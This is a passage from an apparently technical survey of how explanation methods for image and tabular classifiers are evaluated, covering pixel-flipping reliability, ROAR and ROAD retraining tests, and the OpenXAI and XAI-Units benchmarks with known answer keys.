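$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings look random. If the pictures disagree half as much as chance would predict, alpha is 0.5. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. After 100 replaced pixels, Tomsett and colleagues found:

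| Order | Replacement value | Alpha with edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Most relevant first | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | Average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Least relevant first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most pictures. Among the four real methods, the one with the best average often does worse than another on a particular picture. Scores also varied with the subject. For instance, heatmaps of frogs generally scored better than those of other classes when the most relevant pixels were flipped first.

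These figures are less of a problem for rankings over a whole dataset. Averaged over 10,000 pictures, the AOPC scores had very narrow margins of error. ImageNet rankings of classifiers also depend on averaging over thousands of photographs, because one photograph is a poor guide to which classifier is better. The low alphas matter most to someone with a single prediction to explain, such as a doctor looking at one scan, because the method that is best on average may not have produced the best heatmap of that scan. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they tested only one model on one dataset, which is enough to show that the scores can be unreliable but not that they always are.

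Hedström and colleagues built a more general reliability check called MetaQuantus. It first alters the picture or the model's weights so slightly that the model's answer stays the same. A good metric should still give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. MetaQuantus then makes changes large enough to alter the model's answer, and a good metric should give clearly different, worse scores. The final score is the average of four results, each between 0 and 1.

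On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698, marginally the highest of the ten metrics tested. Faithfulness Correlation, a related metric that replaces groups of pixels and correlates the resulting drops in the model's output with the attributions, scored 0.480. After the slight changes, each of the three explanation methods kept its rank about 71% of the time under pixel flipping, but only about a third of the time under Faithfulness Correlation, the same as if the methods were ranked at random.

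Pixel flipping is one of the steadier metrics as long as its settings stay fixed. MetaQuantus compared metrics by varying the images and the model's weights, but it kept the replacement value fixed.

### Changes with the replacement value

When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most relevant pixels with the average colour, the best method on average was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the slope of the model's score at that pixel. With random colours, the best was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. The margins of error were tiny, so testing more pictures would not resolve this conflict. The results differ partly because painting an outline in the average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, while random colours break it up. Heatmaps that concentrate on outlines therefore do better with random colours.

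Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested this on a larger scale. They applied nine explanation methods to 2,000 ImageNet pictures and compared each metric's rankings of the methods under four replacement values (black, white and two kinds of random value). For pixel flipping, Kendall's tau between two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, so the two rankings agreed on the order of fewer than 60% of pairs of methods. Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement, on average, between different language model benchmarks.

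Selectivity, a variant that replaces square patches instead of scattered pixels, was much steadier. For any two replacement values, tau was above 0.85, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of more than 92% of pairs. Larger patches may therefore partly remedy this kind of instability.

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked how far a researcher could push a result by choosing the settings. They allowed three step sizes, three replacement values (two kinds of noise and a blur) and the option of rescaling the attributions, which makes 18 combinations. All the options were common in the literature, so a reviewer would have little reason to object to any of them. They compared three methods:

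- Saliency uses the slope of the model's score at each pixel.
- LRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer.
- KernelSHAP estimates SHAP's division of credit by removing groups of features.

The clearest case was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. The scores are areas under the curve, so lower is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Winner |
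|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |

Any of the three methods can come first. The gaps between Saliency and KernelSHAP in the last two rows are small for a test on 500 pictures and may be noise. The change for LRP is less likely to be noise, since it goes from first place to a distant last.

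The ImageNet ranking is probably less secure than it looks from the four settings that Wickstrøm and colleagues report in detail. Saliency had the best score in all four, but it came last when they averaged its rank over all 18 combinations. They searched for large gaps in the scores rather than changes of rank, so they may have missed settings in which Saliency loses.

As a defence, they propose using that average rank, which they call the Mean Resilience Rank, as the result. This leaves less room for picking a convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to include, and running them all takes a lot of computation. Averaging can also hide the answers to distinct questions. In the example of $3a + 2b$, each of the two replacement values gives a clear answer, but averaging over them produces a tie between $a$ and $b$.

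### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap made without using the model can be faithful to it only by luck. This is a rare case where researchers know roughly what result a good test should give.

Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector did badly, as it should, when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but it was among the best when the least relevant were removed first. An edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs, so the classifier's score stays high and the edge detector does well on the test.

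Stassin and colleagues included three dummy heatmaps, which showed random values, an edge detector's output and a bright blob in the middle of the picture. With ResNet-50, one of their networks, both pixel flipping and Selectivity ranked the random heatmap well. None of the faithfulness metrics they tested put all three dummies near the bottom for every model and dataset. Selectivity had been the most consistent metric when the replacement value changed, so even a fairly reliable test can rank noise well.

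A likely reason is that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the model's training data. A random heatmap scatters replaced pixels over the whole photograph, and that speckle may confuse a classifier wherever it falls. The score then drops because the picture is unfamiliar, but the drop still counts as evidence that the heatmap found important pixels. One response is to retrain the model on altered pictures.

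### How little practice is shared

Many researchers have avoided these problems by not measuring the quality of their explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heatmaps that looked sensible. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study, with some papers including both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the application, which comes to about 5% of all the papers.

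The quantitative papers often measured different properties. Nauta and colleagues list twelve that an explanation can have, including correctness (their word for faithfulness) and compactness. Most of the quantitative papers measured only one or two of these. Among the 73 that measured exactly one, it was often coherence, their word for plausibility.

In a slightly wider set of 361 papers, they list 31 that test explanations by deleting or adding features step by step, as pixel flipping does. About twice as many compare explanations with what people would expect from domain knowledge, a test that the source-tag heatmap would have failed.

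Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, while the share with only anecdotes fell. But the number of metrics has also grown. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identified 362 publications that introduced metrics for explanations or variants of such metrics. It sorts the more than 400 metrics in these publications into 41 groups. The group that covers pixel flipping and related metrics draws on 75 publications, while eight groups draw on only one each.

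Dembinsky and colleagues counted how many metrics have been proposed, not how often each is used, so a few metrics may still account for most published evaluations. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good explanation. A researcher who reports an AOPC of 0.3, for example, has no agreed way to tell whether that is high.

### Toolkits, checklists and standards

Software toolkits are one attempt to standardize these tests. Quantus, an open-source library by Hedström and others, provides many metrics through a common interface; Dembinsky and colleagues list 27. Two teams that run the same function with the same settings don't have to worry that their code differs. But users still choose the settings. Stassin and colleagues used Quantus for their metrics, and their rankings still changed with the replacement value. Users also have many toolkits to choose from. One review cited by Dembinsky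 and colleagues found 86 metrics across 17 toolkits.

Wickstrøm and colleagues go further and suggest an open database of benchmark results, built on tools such as Quantus. This could save researchers from rerunning computationally demanding tests, if each result is stored with its full settings.

Reporting checklists address the problem by having researchers disclose their choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It is based on five choices that papers often leave unstated, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the method compares against. In pixel flipping, both of these correspond to the choice of replacement value. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose evaluation cards for the metrics themselves. Fresz and colleagues mention an earlier example, Explanation Fact Sheets, which record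 the relevant properties of an explanation method.

If researchers fill in checklists honestly, a reader could see that one paper replaced pixels with zeros and another replaced them with averages. The reader would then know why the papers rank $a$ and $b$ differently, but not which ranking to use.

A technical standard could prescribe the settings, but the 2021 NIST report did not. Four years later, Dembinsky and colleagues still described a field without standardised evaluation protocols and cited repeated calls for unified standards. A useful standard would have to fix every setting in the table above, probably separately for each kind of data. Replacing pixels with black may be tolerable in a colour photograph, for example, but it changes little in an image of a white digit on a black background.

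### What a common protocol would fix

A common protocol would make results comparable. If everyone used zeros, every paper would rank $b$ above $a$, and researchers could add a new explanation method to an existing table without rerunning the old ones. A common protocol would also remove the freedom that Wickstrøm and colleagues exploited, because researchers could no longer choose the settings after seeing the scores.

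An agreed protocol would not make the test valid. If a standard required replacing pixels with zeros, everyone would ask the same question, but a user may need the answer to a different one. The standard would also favor explanation methods that use zero as their built-in reference, for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

ImageNet's protocol also contains arbitrary choices, but they turned out to have little effect on how models rank. In pixel flipping, changing only the replacement value can change how explanation methods rank. If a standard fixed that value, all studies might agree and the ranking would look as settled as ImageNet's, but only because nobody was varying the setting that could change it.

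A more informative protocol would require researchers to test several replacement values and report the ranking under each, as Stassin and colleagues recommend. It could also require every comparison to include a random heatmap and an edge detector, so that readers can see when the test gives noise a high score. Staying ahead under all the settings, with these two dummies well behind, would be much stronger evidence that a method is faithful than winning under one fixed setting.

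Even that would be indirect evidence, and direct evidence is hard to get. Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce correct heatmaps to compare against by generating simple pictures from rules, like those used in tests of human visual reasoning. They could work out the correct heatmaps only for very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what happened with their CIFAR-10 network.

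## ROAR: removing pixels and retraining the model

In a deletion test, a classifier's score can fall just because the damaged picture is unlike anything in its training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. The label "crossword puzzle" fits a picture covered in black squares, but it doesn't help identify which parts of the flatworm mattered. The researchers also ran a deletion test on explanations from LIME, the method behind the wolf-and-husky experiment. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than removing random patches.

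In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures remained, but the original network couldn't use it because the pictures were too different from those it was trained on.

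### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues therefore built retraining into the test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. The explanation method produces a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every picture with the average colour.
3. The researcher trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the damaged training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.
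4. The researcher repeats this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks at each level.

The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method scores. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two rankings that ignore the model, random pixels and an edge detector. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels removed, they found:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
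|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random pixels | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% |

The last three are widely used. The gradient uses the same slopes as Saliency in the chest X-ray test. Integrated gradients adds up such slopes on a path from a black image to the photograph, and guided backprop discards negative signals as it passes the score back through the network. All three did worse than a random choice of pixels on every dataset once at least 30% of the pixels were removed. The two best methods, applied here to the plain gradient, make 15 noisy copies of the picture and compute a heatmap for each. VarGrad takes the variance of the 15 heatmaps, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps without squaring them, generally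 did no better than a single heatmap.

These results took a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators (their word for ways of ranking pixels) on three datasets, ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101. They used five levels of pixel removal, both for the main test, which removes the top-ranked pixels, and for a reverse version, which keeps them. This produced 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

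Adding one explanation method to the ROAR results for ImageNet takes 25 full training runs, plus heatmaps for about 1.3 million training pictures. Scoring a finished classifier on ImageNet, by contrast, takes one pass over 50,000 test pictures and no training. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on eight methods with three networks per removal level, or 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required. Needing this much computation makes ROAR results hard for other groups to check.

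### The retrained network is not the one being explained

ROAR scores a heatmap of one network by the accuracy of a second, retrained network. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR, describes the result as more an indicator of the key features in a dataset than a measure of a particular model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) excludes ROAR from its general framework for faithfulness tests because the framework covers only tests that keep the model fixed.

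Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative to the model or other pixels contain the same information. If the information is duplicated, they expect accuracy to fall sharply at a higher level of removal, once all the copies are gone.

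The horse classifier that relied on a source tag is a difficult case for this reply. A faithful heatmap ranks the tag first. If the tag is removed from every picture, a new model can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy should hardly fall. Removing more pixels doesn't help, because the score then depends on how the heatmap ranks pixels that the original model barely used, and a faithful heatmap need not rank the horse above the grass.

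Hooker and colleagues concede that a random ranking can beat the best ranking when a model ignores some of its inputs, but they argue that deep networks let every feature contribute. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reply in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) that a trained network is not guaranteed to use all the relevant information in its data.

#### The test on artificial data

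To support their reply, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends on a signal $z$. Only four features contain this signal, because the vector $a$ is zero for the other 12. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features by different amounts, given by $d$, and each feature also has its own noise, $\epsilon$.

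Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative features remained. They concluded that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking.

However, the linear model has a use for the other 12 features. A version with three features shows why:

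$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z}{5} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

With a little separate noise on each feature, a least-squares model relies almost entirely on $x_2 - x_3$, which cancels $\eta$ and leaves $z/5$. Setting $x_3$ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 56%. A retrained model can use $x_2 - x_1 = z/10$ instead, which brings accuracy back to nearly 100%. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant, even though the original model depended on it.

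The linear model for the 16-feature data cancels noise in the same way. The deletion test correctly showed that the model used those 12 features, although ROAR also correctly showed that the data contained enough information without them. An explanation of the model should be judged by which features the model used, so this experiment supports the objection more than the reply.

#### Negative pixels

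Cai and colleagues found another reason common methods do badly under ROAR. Many heatmaps give a pixel a negative number if it counts against the model's answer. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest numbers first, so the negative ones stay in the picture longest and can reveal a lot about the class. In one heatmap of a handwritten 7, for example, the negative pixels form a 1, and a new network can learn that this leftover shape means "7".

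They tested integrated gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, keeping only 10% of the pixels each time. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached 78.62% accuracy. Networks trained on the pixels that integrated gradients ranked lowest reached 97.02%, so the method looked much worse than random under ROAR. But networks trained on its highest-ranked pixels reached 98.99%, so the pixels at both ends of the ranking were informative.

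This fits an earlier result from Hooker and colleagues. When they squared the numbers in the basic heatmaps, so that strongly negative pixels ranked as high as strongly positive ones, these methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the pixels an explanation ranks highest and retraining only the network's last layer. This leaves most of the model being explained unchanged and, in their setup, runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. As evidence for the test, they report that integrated gradients came first on three small datasets, as they expected from theory. This is weak evidence, because a test of explanation methods shouldn't need to assume which one is best.

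### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identify a different leak. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a flat patch of average colour. The retrained network can still get every answer right by checking which side the patch is on, so its accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the heatmap a bad score.

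They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the map of which pixels are gone) and $x'$ the damaged picture. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if the damaged picture shows exactly where the mask was, as it does when the removed pixels are filled with a single colour.

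Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels were removed. These networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full photographs. A network in a ROAR experiment could therefore classify many pictures by the shape of the removed area.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can distort a ranking. The researchers replaced increasing shares of a heatmap with random noise, which gave them six versions whose correct order they knew. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a late layer of the network and produces coarse blobs. On CIFAR-100, when the most important pixels were removed first, ROAR ranked the six versions almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest near the top. Its rank correlation was 0.99, where a perfect test would have had −1.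 The researchers attribute this to information leakage and possible problems in retraining. ROAR did much better on their time-series data.

#### What ROAD fixes

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

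They compared eight explanation methods, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings of the methods (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The remaining disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

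The filled pictures also look more like ordinary photographs, which makes retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and took 33 seconds to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. It also avoids the main objection to ROAR, because it tests the network that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

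Vision transformers process a picture as a set of patches, so removed patches can be dropped instead of filled in, as Jain and colleagues did. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did something similar with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, blocking the network's attention to the removed patches. The best explanation method scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512, where lower is better. When they instead replaced the same patches with an extreme dark value, the scores were 0.346 and 0.355, so the dark patches hid most of the difference between the best method and random removal. Patches can't be dropped for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which need a complete picture.

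### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

ROAD addresses what a network can learn from the outline of the removed pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied a bias that comes from how much information the removal destroys. They altered finished heatmaps without consulting the model, the data or the explanation method. The data processing inequality, a theorem, implies that such an alteration can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score afterward can't be evidence that the heatmap has become more informative about the model.

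#### A counterexample with two features

Song and colleagues first prove that this can happen. Their example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1. The label always equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ is useless for predicting it. One way to read the example is to imagine two models, a good one that relies on $x_1$ and a bad one that relies on $x_2$. A faithful attribution is (2, 1) for the first model and (1, 2) for the second, so anyone who sees it can tell which model it describes.

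The alteration replaces the attribution $(a_1, a_2)$ with $(a_1 + a_2,\; a_1 + a_2 - 0.5)$. Since the two numbers always add up to 3, the result is (3, 2.5) for both models, and the attribution no longer contains any information about which model it came from. ROAR then removes the higher-ranked feature and retrains:

| | Model relying on $x_1$ | Model relying on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful attribution | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
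| Feature removed | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Accuracy after retraining | 50% | 100% |
| Altered attribution | (3, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Feature removed | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Accuracy after retraining | 50% | 50% |

If the two models are equally common, the average accuracy is 75% for the faithful attributions and 50% for the altered ones. Lower accuracy is better, so the altered attributions score better, because they always highlight the feature that determines the label, even for a model that ignores it.

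#### Experiments on real pictures

Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in photographs. They began with two ways of removing pixels that ignore the model completely, scattered random pixels and one random rectangle. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the accuracy after retraining was:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
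| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Removing a random rectangle therefore gets a far better ROAR score than removing randomly scattered pixels, although the rectangle is just as uninformative about the model. As a result, any method that removes whole regions can easily beat Hooker and colleagues' random baseline. They noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. This difference may explain some of the large lead that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared had.

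Blurring a heatmap makes its high values clump together, so ROAR removes larger connected regions. Song and colleagues tried this with nine kinds of heatmap, including baselines, on three datasets at three levels of removal, for a total of 81 comparisons. They used a Gaussian blur, which averages nearby values, and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. The altered heatmap beat the original in most cases:

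| Test | Gaussian blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, and some of the differences were small. The 81 comparisons are also not independent, because they share datasets and networks.

A more favourable explanation of the blur result is possible. Blurring adds no information, but it might improve a noisy heatmap by averaging out its errors. The random rectangle is harder to explain this way, because it contains no estimate to improve. Song and colleagues also found that, before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This is only a correlation, but together with the rectangle result it makes a substantial bias likely.

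The bias toward smooth heatmaps doesn't explain every ROAR result. Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM heatmaps scored better with added noise, though the bias should have made them score worse. Leakage through the mask may have affected that result more than the bias did.

ROAD fills in the removed pixels, but its scores still favour heatmaps that remove large connected regions. Averaging the neighbouring pixels restores an isolated pixel fairly well, but it can't recreate a bird's head from the surrounding sky. Even when the filling hides where the head was, ROAD can give a heatmap a better score for removing it in one piece, whether or not the classifier used it.

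### What a good ROAR score shows

Researchers still use ROAR to support new methods. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels, as chosen by its method, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% after retraining, much lower than with rival methods. The paper concludes that its method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decisions.

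The score shows only that removing the marked pixels took away information about the class that a new network couldn't recover from the rest of the picture. A method that always marked the main object, without examining the classifier, could do equally well. Showing that an explanation is faithful requires evidence about the original network, for example from ROAD or from dropping patches in a transformer.

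A good ROAR score would be more convincing if researchers also reported how smooth the heatmaps are, as Song and colleagues recommend. Researchers could also include random rectangles as a baseline and blur the rival heatmaps to the same degree. If a method still scored better in both comparisons, its lead would be less likely to come from the shape of the removed regions.

A bad score is even harder to interpret. The heatmap may be wrong, or the new network may have learned from duplicate information, negative pixels or the outline of the mask. Hooker and colleagues found that gradients and integrated gradients do no better than random, but this is therefore not good evidence that these methods fail to describe the original model.

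## OpenXAI and XAI-Units: using models whose answers are known

Deletion tests and ROAR give only indirect evidence of what a model relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing explanation methods on a model they already understand. If the model is simple enough to read, or was built to behave in a known way, they can write down the correct explanation beforehand and check each method's output against it.

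Controlling the data isn't enough to establish the correct explanation, because a model can predict the labels without using the rule that produced them. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, keeps a catalogue of evaluation methods that lists many datasets whose labels follow a known rule, such as pictures assembled from simple shapes. Ideally there is only one way to get the labels right, but some of these datasets allow several. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, so a model can use C and D instead and still be accurate. A faithful explanation of that model would name C and D, but a benchmark that treats A and B as the correct answer would count it as wrong.

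### OpenXAI: reading the answer from a linear model

OpenXAI is an open-source benchmark for explanations of models that use tabular data. It has one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, on subjects such as lending, criminal justice and heart disease. Each comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The first release included six attribution methods and a baseline that assigns random numbers. Public leaderboards compare the methods, and researchers can ask to have their own methods added.

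The benchmark's eleven metrics cover faithfulness and stability:

- Six faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with an answer key. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that also appear at the top of the key, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the same positions.
- Two faithfulness metrics need no key. PGI adds noise to the features an explanation ranks as important and measures how far the prediction moves. PGU does the same with the unimportant features, so a lower value is better.
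- Three stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output.

Agarwal and colleagues assess fairness by comparing a method's average scores for different groups, such as men and women. On Adult Income, a set of census records, they found the most notable gaps for gradient × input and SHAP.

The answer key comes from the logistic regression. This model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability $p$. Agarwal and colleagues treat the coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. These are some of their results on HELOC, a set of 9,871 credit records with 23 features:

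| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 |

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, does little better than random numbers on feature agreement and worse on rank agreement. But the gradient could hardly have lost. The slope of a logistic regression's output with respect to feature $i$ is

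$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the coefficient. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient always ranks features exactly as the key does.

Neural networks have no coefficients to read off in this way, so OpenXAI relies on metrics such as PGI for its networks on real data. The synthetic dataset is meant to help because its features are independent, which rules out substitutes like C and D, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that an accurate model trained on it will follow the key. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) objects that real training produces imperfect models, which may not follow the key.

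### XAI-Units: building a model to fit the answer

Lee and colleagues get around this by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network computes a known function exactly. They compare the tests to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Each network has one behaviour that might trip up an explanation method, and a matching generator produces data for it. For example:

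- Weighted features: the output is a weighted sum.
- Conflicting features: one feature cancels another. A normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but it means less if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- Interacting features: a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of another feature, as when salary counts differently for old and young applicants.
- Pertinent negatives: a value of zero matters, as with a heart rate of zero.
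- Boolean OR: the output is true if at least one input is true.

For most tests, the score is the mean squared error between the attributions and the key, so zero is perfect. The results for four methods on the hand-built networks were:

| Behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
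| Conflicting features | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Pertinent negatives | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Boolean OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Some failures are easy to trace. Gradient × input gives no credit to a feature whose value is zero, because it multiplies the gradient by that value. When two features cancel out, the gradient inside the hand-built network is also zero, so gradient-based methods give neither feature any credit.

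The large gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling may come from how many samples each one used. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP matches the exact values in expectation. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's errors to the linear model that it fits to the network's outputs.

The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. One network has features that can't affect its prediction, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, assigned them large attribution scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero after they corrected it. Without a known answer, users could easily have mistaken the bug for a property of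 the model.

### Two keys for one model

Both benchmarks include a model that is essentially a weighted sum, but their results for it conflict. Gradient × input and SHAP score near the bottom in OpenXAI, while gradient × input and both estimates of Shapley values score perfectly in XAI-Units. The results differ because OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation, while XAI-Units derives the correct explanation by replacing features with a reference value, usually zero.

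In the model $f = 2a + b$, suppose the features are independent and each averages zero in the data. At $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, the output is 1.4, while the average output is 0. The coefficients are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ ranks first by coefficient.

SHAP instead uses Shapley values. To calculate them, start from the average output and reveal the features' true values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the formula for $d$ features:

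$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \left[ \mathbb{E}(f \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - \mathbb{E}(f \mid x_S) \right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features already revealed, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With two features there are two orders. Revealing $a$ first moves the expected output from 0 to 0.4, and revealing it second moves the output from 1.0 to 1.4, so $a$ gets 0.4 either way. The same calculation gives $b$ 1.0, so $b$ ranks first.

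| | $a$ | $b$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 | How much would the output change if this feature rose by one unit? |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 1.0 | How much of the difference from the average output comes from this feature? |

Both answers are correct. Someone who wants to raise the output should change $a$, if a unit of $a$ is as easy to change as a unit of $b$. Someone who wants to know why the output is 1.4 rather than 0 should look mainly at $b$. The earlier example of $3a + 2b$ had two answers because researchers could choose between two replacement values, but this one has two even though everyone agrees that the average is zero.

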